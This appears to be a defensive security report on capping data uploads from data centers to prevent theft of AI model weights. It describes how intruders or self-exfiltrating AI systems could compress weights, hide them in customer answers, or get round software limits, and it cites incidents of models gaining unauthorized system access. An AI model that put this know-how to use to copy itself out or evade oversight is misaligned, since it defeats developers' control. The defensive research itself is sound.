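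Asking 100 questions instead of ten brought small and inconsistent gains. Having Opus write the questions as well helped more on two of the harder benchmarks, raising recovery to 52% on the Python tasks and 13% on Humanity's Last Exam. But the outer data center can't reproduce Opus's questions without having Opus, so the questions would have to cross the boundary too.

All of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check. Rinberg and colleagues didn't test the method on advice, creative writing or summaries, and they expect it to perform quite differently there. It also helps little when the small model lacks a fact or can't do a calculation. Their example is the first five decimal places of the square root of 17.

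### What the ratios mean in days

Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day, counting each token as 2 bytes, or 16 bits. The compression ratios use baselines close to 16 bits per token, so they apply to his estimate almost unchanged. If he had counted letters instead, at perhaps 4 bytes per token, 1 TB would contain half as many tokens, and every delay below would double.

If each token takes b bits after compression, using the full cap to copy out a 1 TB model takes 16 ÷ b days. For rewriting and question-asking, b is the number of bits used per token of the original answer.

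| Method | Text it was tested on | Bits per token | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 16 | 1 day |
| Mistral-7B alone | LMSYS chats | 2.7 | 6 days |
| Mistral-7B with adapters | Wikipedia | 2.2 | 7 days |
| Mistral-7B with the right adapter | LMSYS chats | 1.35 | 12 days |
| Small Pythia model imitating a larger one | Alpaca answers | just under 1 | just over 16 days |
| Short rewrite, then Mistral-7B | AIME solutions | 0.58 | 27 days |
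| Greenblatt's optimistic figure | untested | 0.1 | 160 days |
| Ten questions, if they always worked | Python tasks | 0.06 | 260 days |

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* gives rounder figures of 5 days for lossless coding, 10 days for lossless coding with adapters, 20 days for rewriting and 250 days for question-asking. The post also says that question-asking isn't ready for production. When it fails, the developer has to fall back on rewriting or lossless coding, and even a small share of these answers makes up most of the compressed traffic. If half the answers needed lossless coding at 1.35 bits per token, the delay would be about 23 days. Even a 100-day delay would require question-asking to work for more than nine answers in ten.

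Lossless coding with adapters is therefore the best compression a developer could count on today, and it shrinks output roughly tenfold. For Google's API traffic and an assumed 3 TB model, this would raise the time needed to copy out the weights from eight hours to nearly four days. The cap also has to allow for traffic that compresses worse than average. If many customers asked for random passwords or encrypted files, which no model can predict, the compressed output could exceed the cap and delay their answers.

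The table assumes that the intruder uses the whole cap. Compression does much less against an intruder who hides data in the wording of normal answers. Suppose each token can hide 0.16 bits without spoiling the text. That is 1% of the traffic at 16 bits per token and 12% at 1.35 bits, but copying out a 1 TB model takes 100 days either way. Shorter answers would slow this kind of copying, because they contain fewer words to hide data in. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* is based on the idea of checking whether outgoing text is predictable. Such a filter would have to run before compression, since well-compressed data looks random.

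### Stronger models behind tighter caps

With more than two layers, a developer could use a capable model for decoding without leaving it exposed. Rinberg and colleagues sketch a design that puts the most capable model at the center, behind the tightest cap, and surrounds it with less capable models behind looser caps. The innermost model only answers yes-or-no questions, and a weaker "gateway" model writes the full text for the customer.

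The same layout works with lossless coding, and *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* says that developers could in theory build this version today. The strongest model's answer would cross the first boundary in very few bits, because the second-strongest model predicts it well. At the next boundary, a weaker model would encode the same answer, which would take more bits. The outer layers would therefore need higher caps, but they would protect less dangerous models.

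This design makes sense only if danger rises with capability. If every model above a certain level is dangerous enough to need the tightest cap, none of them can run in the outer layers, and the extra layers may add nothing.

### Keeping both ends in step

Arithmetic coding can fail if the two copies of the weak model disagree even slightly. Adler and Tang (2026) explain in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* that chips round numbers as they calculate, so doing the same sums in a different order can give slightly different probabilities. Different hardware or software versions can have the same effect. If a difference makes the decoder choose a wrong token, that token becomes part of the context for the next prediction, and the rest of the message usually decodes to nonsense. Many earlier experiments avoided the problem because they compressed and decompressed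 on a single machine.

A developer that owns both data centers can reduce the risk by using identical hardware, software and settings on both sides, though this is somewhat slower. It can also use a coder that tolerates small differences between the two sides' predictions. Adler and Tang designed PMATIC, which rounds the predictions to coarser values and adds "helper bits" so that both sides end up with the same ones. They proved that it decodes correctly as long as the differences stay within a set bound. *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch* (Hu and Tang, 2026) proposes a coder that can handle arbitrarily large differences, provided they follow a certain structure.

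This tolerance requires extra bits. When Rinberg and colleagues used PMATIC on 90 transcripts of their question game, it needed 0.75 bits per token, against a theoretical minimum of 0.45. The extra 0.3 bits would be acceptable at 1.35 bits per token, but they are three times Greenblatt's optimistic figure of 0.1 bits for the whole token. A developer aiming for 0.1 would need either near-perfect agreement between the two sides or a way to correct their disagreements with fewer bits.

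The question game has the same weakness. If the two copies of Haiku come up with different questions, Opus's "yes" may be matched to the wrong one. The outer data center can avoid this by sending its questions in over a one-way link, since the cap doesn't restrict incoming data.

### Computing cost and message overhead

Both data centers have to run the weak model on every token of output. Adler and Tang warn that this can make compression prohibitively slow. At the volume assumed for Google's API, the weak model would have to process 4.6 trillion tokens a day at each data center. The decoder also has to decompress each answer one token at a time, which adds to the customer's wait.

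Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it, so the inner data center has to send many small messages. At 0.1 bits per token, even one of Greenblatt's bundles of 128 answers would contain only 16 bytes of text, less than half the overhead of an ordinary internet packet. His custom protocol would label each bundle with an ID of only 8 or 16 bits. A developer could instead leave the overhead outside the cap, but would then have to prevent an intruder from hiding data in it. Greenblatt thinks doing so is somewhat harder than counting every bit sent.

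## How far can the weights be compressed before they leave?

An intruder can also compress the weights before sending them. Shrinking them to a tenth of their size cuts the copying time to a tenth, which cancels out the developer's gain from compressing customers' answers tenfold. The intruder also has more freedom in how to compress, because customers often need the exact text of an answer, while a copy of a model can lose some precision and still be worth stealing.

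The main counterargument to upload limits is that attackers could compress the weights before copying them out. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika claimed that a language model could be compressed up to 16-fold with little loss, cutting the time needed to copy it out from months to days. In January 2026, they and two colleagues published a full paper that raised the figure to between 16-fold and 100-fold. Their evidence for 16-fold compression is much stronger than their evidence for 100-fold.

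### Exact copies and rounded copies

Compressing the file without changing any of the weights saves only about a third of its size. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, each weight has 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its rough size and 7 for its precise value. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026), a technical report from Cloudflare, notes that the 8 bits for rough size hold only about 2.6 bits of information. The other 8 bits are almost incompressible, so an exact copy still needs about 10.6 bits per weight.

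To shrink the file further, an intruder has to round the weights, which engineers call quantization. A weight stored at 4 bits can take only 16 different values, usually multiplied by a scale that it shares with neighboring weights. Many developers already quantize weights to save memory. In *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Benazir, Chen and colleagues (2026) rounded Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, to roughly 4 bits. The file shrank from 61 GB to under 19 GB, while the average score on seven kinds of task fell only from 81.4% to 81.3%. Scores were far lower with formats close to 1 bit.

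A thief may be able to compress weights further than formats made for everyday use do, because those formats have to be decoded quickly while the model is in service. In tests by Benazir and colleagues, one format close to 1 bit used half as much memory as the 4-bit format but processed prompts at 41% of the speed. A thief can decode the weights once, after they arrive, and then run the model in a faster format. The thief can also accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training.

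### Repairing a damaged copy

Brown's team sorted small blocks of weights into groups, stored one typical block for each group, and then trained the compressed model further to restore its abilities. They tested the compressed models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%, and compared them with models compressed by AQLM, an established method.

| Model | Repair training | Bits per parameter | MMLU, repaired copy | MMLU, AQLM |
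|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (original: 56.5) | 1 billion tokens | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| | | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-7B (original: 70.5) | 50 million tokens | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |
| | | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

The smaller model's results support the claim of 16-fold compression fairly well. At 1.15 bits per parameter, the copy was 14 times smaller than a 16-bit original and lost only 1.6 points. At 0.58 bits it lost 8 points, about a quarter of the original's margin over guessing. Copies compressed with AQLM did no better than guessing at either size.

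MMLU understates the damage. On ordinary web text, the 1.15-bit copy's average loss (a measure of prediction error) rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it gave the correct next token about a third less probability than the original did. At 2.03 bits, the loss was 3.33, close to the original's.

The larger model kept less of its ability, and above 2 bits the new method was barely better than AQLM or slightly worse. This may be because the larger model got too little repair training. Qwen2-7B has nearly five times as many parameters as Qwen2-1.5B but got a twentieth of the repair training, or about a ninetieth as much per parameter. These runs therefore don't show whether a thief could repair a large model compressed to about 1 bit.

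A heavily compressed large model can still be more worth copying than an uncompressed small one. At 2.26 bits per weight, Qwen2-7B takes up about 2 GB and scores 61.2, while Qwen2-1.5B at 16 bits takes up 3 GB and scores 56.5.

The largest figure is a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, to 0.1 bits per parameter. The team measured only the average difference between the compressed weights and the originals, and didn't have the resources to test what the model could still do. Some weights matter much more than others, so a copy with a small average error could still work badly. The lowest rate among the MMLU results is 0.58 bits per parameter, a 28-fold compression, so those results don't cover most of the range from 16-fold to 100-fold.

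Repairing a frontier model would be a large project. If a model with 1 trillion parameters needed as much repair per parameter as Qwen2-1.5B got, the repair would take about 670 billion tokens. That is about a thirtieth of the 20 trillion that the Chinchilla rule recommends for training such a model from scratch, so the thief would still save most of the training cost. But the thief would need a large cluster of AI chips. An AI system that copied itself out would also need access to one, or would have to run as a damaged copy.

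### Compressing trillion-parameter models

Both Qwen2 models use all their parameters for every token. Many of the largest models instead use the mixture-of-experts design, which has separate groups of parameters called "experts", and an intruder has to take all of them to get the complete model. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) puts recent open models of this type at roughly 750 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

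One of them, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot released it in a 4-bit format that takes up about 595 GB, or 4.8 bits per parameter. Compressing this file to 1 bit per parameter would make it about five times smaller, compared with 16 times if it started at 16 bits. Brown's team measures compression from 16 bits, which overstates what an intruder gains if the developer already runs the model at 4 or 8 bits. But this doesn't help the defender, because the compressed file is the same size whatever format it started in.

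In *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) rounded the experts of Kimi-K2.5 and its successor, Kimi-K2.6, from 4.5 bits per weight to 2.13. Kimi-K2.6 lost little, falling from 90.0% to 87.8% on the AIME mathematics competition and from 87.2% to 83.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Kimi-K2.5 lost more, falling from 89.3% to 76.6% on GPQA. It also did worse on all five agentic tests, including a fall from 50% to 43% on operating-system tasks.

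Part of the difference may come from the sample texts that guided the rounding. The researchers used mostly mathematics and code for Kimi-K2.5 and a broader mix for Kimi-K2.6. On a smaller model, switching to the broader mix raised the GPQA score from 70.7% to 76.8%. Whoever compresses a model therefore has some control over which abilities it keeps.

This kind of compression also takes little hardware. Dadgarnia and colleagues processed Kimi-K2.5 in 24 hours on eight H200 chips. An intruder would have to compress the weights on the developer's machines before the upload, but could repair them afterwards. A defender therefore has to rule out unexplained computing jobs on machines that can read the weights, as well as unexplained traffic.

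Not every method works at 2 bits. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that on Mixtral, an older mixture-of-experts model, rounding all the experts to 3 bits did almost no harm, but rounding them all to 2 bits did significant damage. Dadgarnia and colleagues say an earlier method, QMoE, was the first to compress a trillion-parameter model to less than 1 bit per parameter. Compression that strong is therefore possible at this scale, but it is uncertain how much of a current model's ability would survive it.

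Brown's team suggests that larger models may be easier to compress, based on the Llama-3-70B result. Lee and colleagues reported results that fit this idea. When they removed half the expert weights and stored the rest at 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters kept 89% of its average score, one with 397 billion kept 94%, and Kimi-K2.5 kept 96%. But Benazir and colleagues found that design mattered more than size. When they removed some experts and rounded the rest, prediction error rose 54% in a model with 235 billion parameters and 31% in one with 35 billion. A developer would therefore have to test how far its own model compresses.

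An intruder could also leave whole experts behind. *REAP the Experts* (2025) reports that removing half the experts from two very large models, one of them Kimi-K2, lowered their scores on ordinary coding tasks by an average of only 1.2%. Benazir and colleagues used the same method to remove a smaller share of the experts from Qwen3-30B. Its score on grade-school mathematics stayed at about 84%, but its MMLU score fell from 84.7% to 74.2%. A thief who wants a model for one purpose may therefore need to take much less data than one who wants all its abilities.

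### The risk model

Brown's team also estimated how compression affects the chance of a successful theft. They assume that the intruder hides pieces of the weights in the model's answers to customer accounts that the intruder also controls. The number of days needed is

T = M × c / (E × N × s)

The values below are for a service that sends only text.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T | Days needed to copy out the weights | – |
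| M | Size of the uncompressed weights | 28.8 trillion bits (3.6 TB) |
| c | Compression ratio | 1/32 |
| E | Data that each account receives per day | 240,000 bits (30 kilobytes) |
| N | Accounts that the intruder controls | 200,000 |
| s | Share of that data that can be hidden content | 0.1 |

Together, the accounts receive 6 GB a day, of which 0.6 GB can be hidden data. At that rate, copying out the uncompressed weights takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years. Compressing them 32-fold shrinks them to 112.5 GB and cuts the time to about 188 days.

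The team then assumes that the defender has a 0.1% chance of discovering the theft each day. The chance of escaping detection for T days is 0.999^T, which is about 0.2% for 6,000 days and 83% for 188 days.

This is equivalent to dividing the payload by the cap and the covert share. The team assumes 100 million users a day, who would together receive 3 TB of text. The intruder's 0.6 GB is 0.02% of that, much less than the 1% in the earlier examples. If an intruder could use 1% of the daily 3 TB, it would copy out the compressed weights in less than four days.

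Almost all of these inputs are guesses. The team chose 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each to represent a model similar to GPT-4, whose size OpenAI hasn't published. They assumed that an intruder could control up to 0.2% of the users before the accounts became obviously suspicious, and that each user receives about ten pages of text a day. The hidden share is based on a study that hid up to 5 bits in each word, when a word takes up about 40 bits as text. The compression ratio of 1/32 means half a bit per parameter, which the team calls extreme. No model in the MMLU table was compressed that far.

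The daily chance of detection is especially uncertain, and it strongly affects the result. If it were 1%, an intruder with compressed weights would escape detection only 15% of the time, not 83%. If it were 0.01%, even an intruder with uncompressed weights would escape detection 55% of the time. The team also assumes that the daily chance stays the same however much data the intruder sends, and acknowledges this as a limitation.

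The type of output matters even more than compression in this model. If each account also receives one 1.5 MB picture a day, the time needed to copy out the weights falls from 6,000 days to 118 without compression, and from 188 days to less than four with it. Adding half an hour of speech a day cuts the time to six days without compression and about four and a half hours with it. Adding half an hour of video as well cuts these times to under four hours and seven minutes, respectively. These estimates assume that an intruder could hide data in a tenth of the output in every format. They strengthen the case for producing pictures and sound on separate servers that don't hold the main model's weights.

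### Both compressions in one example

The table below combines the two compressions for a model with 1 trillion parameters that normally runs at 8 bits. It uses the estimate of 1 TB of text a day from *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. By compressing this text about tenfold with lossless coding and adapters, the developer can lower the cap to 100 GB a day. In this scenario, the intruder uses the whole cap.

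| Bits per parameter | Size | Time at 1 TB a day | Time at 100 GB a day | Evidence for this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 TB | 1 day | 10 days | Starting point |
| 4.8 | 595 GB | 14 hours | 6 days | Kimi-K2.5 as released |
| 2.4 | 300 GB | 7 hours | 3 days | Kimi-K2.5 with experts at 2.13 bits, some abilities reduced |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 3.5 hours | 1.4 days | Qwen2-1.5B after repair |
| 0.5 | 63 GB | 1.5 hours | 15 hours | Assumed in the risk model |
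| 0.1 | 13 GB | 18 minutes | 3 hours | Llama-3-70B, weight error only |

The two compressions cancel out at 0.8 bits per parameter, where the copy takes one day, as it would if neither side compressed anything. The best evidence for trillion-parameter models is at about 2.4 bits, so for now the developer gains more from compression than the intruder does, but it still has only three days to notice that its customers aren't getting answers. If 0.5 bits turns out to work on large models, the intruder will gain more.

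If the intruder hides data in the wording of normal answers, compressing the output helps much less, but compressing the weights still shortens the copying time in proportion. At 0.16 hidden bits per token, copying 1 TB takes 100 days. Compressing the weights to 2.4 bits per parameter cuts this to 30 days, and compressing them to 0.5 bits cuts it to about six. Against such an intruder, a developer has to send fewer words, make data harder to hide, or detect the hidden data.

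Weight compression also weakens the claim that an upload cap could make copying impossible over a model's whole life. The GPT-6 example in the Redwood Research post put the weights at 100 TB, ten times the 10 TB of compressed output. It assumed that GPT-4's weights compress to 1 TB, or about 4.4 bits per parameter if GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters. At 0.5 bits per parameter, GPT-6's weights would shrink to about 11 TB, only slightly more than the output.

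### Distilling a smaller model

An intruder could take a smaller model instead of compressing the weights of a large one. In distillation, a small "student" model is trained to imitate the answers of a large "teacher". A student with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, uploading it would take less than four hours, while uploading the 1 TB teacher would take ten days.

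The student would usually be less capable than its teacher. Producing it inside the data center would take a lot of computing, because the teacher has to write the training text and the student has to learn from it. If nobody had authorized the job, running it would itself be a rogue internal deployment. For an AI system trying to preserve itself, a student would also be an imitation rather than a true copy.

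Distillation can also happen entirely outside the data center, when a customer collects the service's answers and trains a student model on them. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) describes distillation through companies' APIs as a growing threat and evaluates defenses against it. An upload limit doesn't stop this, because it is designed to let answers through, and a billion tokens of them take up only about 2 GB. A developer has to rely on other measures, such as limits on each account or checks for customers who seem to be collecting training data.

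The weak model in Greenblatt's compression scheme is also trained to imitate the strong one, and it is already in the outer data center, which has a looser upload limit.

### Making the weights harder to compress

A developer might try to train a model whose weights don't compress well. Brown's team did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B by penalizing similarities between different parts of its weights, since compression exploits such patterns. After 100 million tokens, the model was only 3% to 10% harder to compress. In the risk model, that would extend the theft from 188 days to between 193 and 206. The result was noisy, and the team measured it by the error in the weights, so it doesn't show how much harder a stolen copy would be to repair.

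The researchers also tried changing the weights at regular intervals, without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times wouldn't fit together. Buck Shlegeris, one of the people Greenblatt credited, had suggested the idea in 2023 and described a way around it. The team found that an intruder could undo much of the changes and get a single layer working again with little effort. Recovering the whole model at once was much harder, but the researchers concluded that the defense isn't enough by itself.

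Another approach would be to make the compressed weights harder to repair. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues) addresses the modification of openly released models for unauthorized uses. If a developer could lock weights against further training, a thief might be unable to repair the damaged copy. This would be a new use for such a lock, and the lock would have to survive the compression.

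### Watermarks

Brown's team is most optimistic about forensic watermarks, which can help trace a theft but don't prevent it. The developer hides a message in each copy by making tiny changes to some of its weights. The message might record the time and the server where that copy was running. Investigators who later find a stolen copy can read the message to learn where and when it leaked, which could help the developer fix the security flaw or take legal action. If an AI system had copied itself out, a watermark could also confirm that a model found on someone else's computers came from a particular data center.

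Adding a 128-bit message to one layer took a tenth of a second on an A100 chip. The team then trained the model further on 1.2 million tokens and could still recover the message without errors. However, repairing Qwen2-1.5B took 1 billion tokens, about 800 times as many, and came after heavy compression that had changed the weights. The team also didn't test the watermark against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

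Investigators need the weights themselves to read this kind of watermark. If a thief keeps the weights private and only offers the model's answers online, investigators would first have to get hold of the machine the model runs on.

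## How can the limit be enforced if the servers themselves are compromised?

An intruder with full control of an inference server can change or disable any upload limit that runs on it and falsify its traffic reports. The limiter therefore has to be a separate machine on the path between the weights and the outside world.

A limit enforced by a separate device can still be vulnerable. If staff can raise it by logging in over the data center's own network, an intruder on that network may be able to do the same with a stolen password. The developer has to decide who can change the limit and where they have to be to do it.

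### The route of one answer

Suppose a customer asks a math question and gets a typical answer of a little over 2 kilobytes. The AI chips, or accelerators, produce the answer's tokens and pass them to the server's ordinary processor and memory, called the host. The host sends them over the data center's internal network to a gateway, a machine that handles customer traffic. The gateway sends the answer to the internet through the building's outside line. The developer can count bytes at the server, at the edge of the group of machines that hold the weights, or at the building's outside line.

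Counting uploads at each server gives the most detail, but the intruder may control the counter. Per-server counts can also miss a copy spread over many machines. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 1 TB model, each server leaks 100 MB. If the servers normally send customers 1 TB a day in total, 100 MB is one day's normal traffic for each server.

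A counter at the edge of the group of servers measures the total data leaving it. It doesn't count traffic between the servers inside, which is enormous when they share a model. Only finished answers have to cross this boundary, so the cap can be low. But every machine with a copy of the weights has to be inside, including storage servers and backups.

A cap on the building's outside line also has to leave room for traffic unrelated to the model. If the developer compresses answers before they leave the inner group, the gateway has expanded them again by this point, so the cap has to be about ten times looser. A second counter here is still useful because it can catch data that got around the inner boundary.

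*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown et al., 2026) also recommends capping transfers between components inside the data center and physically separating the language model's servers from those that assemble the final output and send it to users. An intruder on the model's servers could then hide data only in what the language model itself sends. In the paper's risk model, stealing heavily compressed weights would then take months instead of minutes.

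### Software, a simple device or a slow cable

| Limiter | Who can raise the limit | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in a firewall or cloud account | Anyone with the right login, from anywhere, in seconds | Customers still get their answers, so nobody may notice |
| Separate device that counts and throttles | Someone who can reach the device in person, if it takes no commands over the network | Traffic stops or passes unlimited, depending on the design |
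| Link that is physically slow | Someone who replaces the equipment or adds a cable | Answers queue at busy times |

A software rule is the cheapest option and the easiest to adjust as traffic grows. But many people may be able to change it, and so may AI agents if the developer lets them manage its network. It can also fail without an attack. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because another company's test environment was misconfigured. That environment was not the boundary around Anthropic's weights, but a similar mistake can leave open any boundary that exists only as settings.

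A separate device can be much simpler because it only has to add up the bytes that pass, compare the total with the allowance, and delay or drop the excess. It doesn't need to read the messages, so it works on encrypted traffic and needs no update when the model changes. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* contrasts a related kind of limit, which uses only the amount and rate of communication, with a network tap, which typically collects the content as well.

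This simplicity makes it easier to show that the device works. Engineers can try to send more than the allowance and measure how much gets through. They don't have to predict how an intruder will disguise the data, because the cap holds whatever the attack, as Rinberg and colleagues point out in their paper on compression. A filter that judges whether each message looks suspicious offers no such guarantee, and an intruder can attack the code that reads the messages, so such filters are more useful as alarms.

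Greenblatt has suggested connecting the inference servers to the outside world only through one extremely basic machine. It could be an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task, with no operating system. The machine would offer only a few functions, such as answering a prompt or fine-tuning the model (training it further on a customer's examples). Outsiders would have far fewer ways to break in because the machine couldn't carry out any other request.

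This would be less convenient for the developer, and Greenblatt concedes that it wouldn't stop every attack. An attacker who had tampered with the servers before they arrived could still send them coded instructions inside ordinary prompts. He considers this kind of isolation separate from the upload limit, since it mainly makes breaking in harder. A developer could build both into one box, but every extra function gives engineers more to check.

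### Several counters on one cable

A developer that relies on one monitoring device has to trust whoever made it. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt proposes several completely separate monitoring systems. A splitter in the fiber-optic cable would give each system its own copy of the signal. Some could come from an unusual manufacturing process, in case the normal supply of chips contains a backdoor. None of the systems would be connected to the internet, and staff would read each system's count from a display. If the counts disagreed, staff would know that at least one system was broken or had been tampered with.

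These counters can measure traffic but not stop it, because the original signal continues down the cable whatever the count. To enforce the cap, the developer also needs a device in the line that can slow the traffic or cut it off.

If that device breaks down, it can either block everything or let everything through. Letting everything through keeps the service running but gives an intruder a reason to break the device. Blocking everything protects the weights but leaves customers without answers until someone repairs the device, so a developer that chooses to block needs a spare that enforces the same cap.

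Information can also leave in the timing of messages, which a byte counter doesn't measure. Greenblatt thinks a developer can keep this leak negligible compared with the data itself. But doing so may require keeping intruders out of the computers that operate the cable, whereas an accurate byte count needs only one working counter. The developer could also remove most of the information in the timing by sending messages of a fixed size at fixed intervals, but the padding needed to fill them would use up part of the cap.

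### A cable that can't go any faster

Greenblatt also wants the upload cables to be physically incapable of high speeds, so that copying the weights would take a long time even if all the monitoring failed. Older network speeds are about right for this. A link of 10 megabits per second, the speed of early office networks, carries at most 108 GB a day, so copying out a 1 TB model would take more than nine days. A link of 100 megabits per second carries just over 1 TB a day, about as much text as Rinberg estimates OpenAI produces daily.

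An intruder with every password in the company couldn't speed up a link whose hardware limits its speed. But a lot of network equipment can run at several speeds, and a slow setting on a fast port is a software rule that an intruder could change. So the developer has to install parts that can't go faster, and replace them when legitimate traffic outgrows them.

A device that counts traffic on the same link can also enforce a daily budget, so an intruder can use less of the idle capacity at quiet times.

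Most of a service's traffic is incoming data, which doesn't threaten the weights and can use a separate cable. Greenblatt suggested making some cables physically one-way, though he didn't know how easy this would be. One approach is to put a transmitter at the outer end of an optical fiber and only a receiver at the inner end. Most internet software relies on the receiver to confirm that data has arrived, so the developer would have to send the confirmations out over the slow link or use software that works without them.

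### The draft standard for the highest security level

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, published its draft standard for SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale. The draft builds on a catalog of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. One of them, SC-7(10), requires an organization to prevent data from being taken out and to test its defenses at intervals it chooses.

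Thiergart and five co-authors also want AI developers to keep model weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas that contain only the machines and software that need direct access to the weights. Hardware has to cap the rate at which data leaves an enclave, so that the cap holds even if nobody detects an attempt to copy the weights. Developers set the cap based on the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that copying the weights out would take unacceptably long. The draft leaves open what the specific thresholds should be and whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a whole building.

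The guidance assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls if it isn't. This condition is easier to meet in the draft's setting than in a commercial service. The enclaves sit inside a larger network that is used mainly for AI research within the company and has no public customers. That network has no connection to the outside world, so an intruder who got weights out of an enclave would still have to get them out of the network.

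Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators that protect the weights from the host server. The weights would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator could decrypt them, so an intruder who controlled the host couldn't read them. Current commercial chips don't fully provide this protection. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend partly on a protected area of the host's processor, and commercial designs don't protect against physical attacks. Even with better chips, an intruder might get data out by combining operations that are harmless on their own, so the upload limit would still be needed.

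This version of the draft contains no measures specifically for AI systems that try to copy themselves out. A hardware cap works the same way whoever is sending the data, but who might help to remove it depends on the sender. An AI system with administrative access could change a software rule far more easily than it could replace a cable.

### Legitimate traffic that strains the cap

The largest legitimate transfer is the model itself. A developer that trains a model at one site and runs it at others has to move the weights between them. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, sending one copy of a 1 TB model would use the whole allowance for ten days. Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model that each contain a full set of weights. If the developer exempts these transfers, the exemption creates a way to copy out the weights, which the cap is supposed to prevent.

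Greenblatt's solution is to train the model in a separate data center, perhaps with an even tighter upload limit, and then physically carry the weights to where they will run. The SL5 draft similarly bars enclaves at different sites from connecting directly over a network, and it requires any transfer above the outgoing limit to travel on encrypted storage devices.

This rule would be hardest on developers that train one model across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible. They speculate that each site could instead train separately, with couriers carrying the updates between sites once a day.

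Staff analysis is a smaller problem, but it happens all the time. A test with a million answers of 2 kilobytes each produces 2 GB, or 2% of a 100 GB daily cap, and a developer may run many such tests. Greenblatt proposes a second protected zone for approved researchers, next to the data center that holds the weights. That data center would have one cap on what it sends to the researchers' zone and another on what it sends to the customer-facing data center. The researchers' zone would have its own upload cap. Researchers could study millions of answers there and take away only a chart or a table of results.

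The developer could limit the number of AI chips in this zone, or the speed of the connections between them, to make weights that leaked into it less useful. Greenblatt also suggests subsidizing outside customers to work in the zone if they use the model heavily and don't need to move much data out.

Much of what a model writes never has to leave the servers. Some services generate several answers to the same question and choose the best, and Beth Barnes suggested to Greenblatt that only the chosen one should be sent out. The others can stay inside, as can the model's reasoning, unless a monitoring system flags something for review. Greenblatt notes that later requests may refer back to this material, so the servers have to store and track it. Thiergart and colleagues go further and suggest that a powerful model could send out only the plan for an experiment, leaving the detailed work to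 a less capable model outside the enclave.

Server logs and remote administration also need some of the upload allowance. Greenblatt expects administrators' commands and the replies to be tiny in total, but full logs can be large, so it makes sense to summarize them before they are sent out. Crash reports need particular care because they can include a copy of a server's memory, which may contain part of the weights.

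Each exemption raises the real limit. If the cap is 100 GB a day but an exempt backup line can carry 1 TB a day, an intruder who can use that line can copy out a 1 TB model in a day. In 2025, Anthropic said it planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" in its security controls generally.

### Carrying the weights out of the building

A network cap doesn't stop a person from carrying the weights out on a storage device. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB. Greenblatt's plan for a data center therefore has thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, electricity and cables. A metal enclosure called a Faraday cage would block radio signals.

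After training begins, nothing would leave the building except people. Guards would search them with metal detectors and X-ray machines, and people would work inside in groups of perhaps five, watching each other. Staff would have to keep broken disks and old servers in the building or destroy them on site. Greenblatt thinks few people would need to enter for maintenance, which could keep the cost manageable. He acknowledges that the searches might miss storage devices without metal parts. He also mentions more exotic possibilities, such as drilling through a wall or hiding a small robot in the building during construction.

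The SL5 draft takes many of its physical measures from the rules for rooms where the US government handles secret information. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the protected areas and requires double-door entrances at every way in. It also requires shielded racks for the machines that process the weights, because electronic equipment gives off signals that someone nearby could pick up. Shared power, cooling and fire-suppression systems may connect one protected area to another, and the draft leaves open how to isolate them.

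These exits matter less if the intruder is an AI system with no human help, because it can't carry out a memory card itself. It would have to persuade or deceive someone who can enter the building, or control a machine that can move things. But if people move weights between sites by hand, they have a legitimate reason to carry them out of the building. Encrypting the weights helps, provided the intruder can't also get the key.

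### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company might eventually have to keep its weights on networks with no outside connection, and describes its preliminary egress controls as a step in that direction.

By February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the controls first among ten notable security measures and no longer called them preliminary. The entry describes them as "network-level restrictions" on transfer rates, which make copying out the weights slower and easier to detect. This is more modest than the 2025 goal of making copying very difficult before anyone detects it. The entry doesn't give the rate or specify whether the limit is a software rule, a separate device or a physically slow link. Another measure on the list stops anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter.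 That could close a route inside a cloud provider's network that a cap on the external connection might miss.

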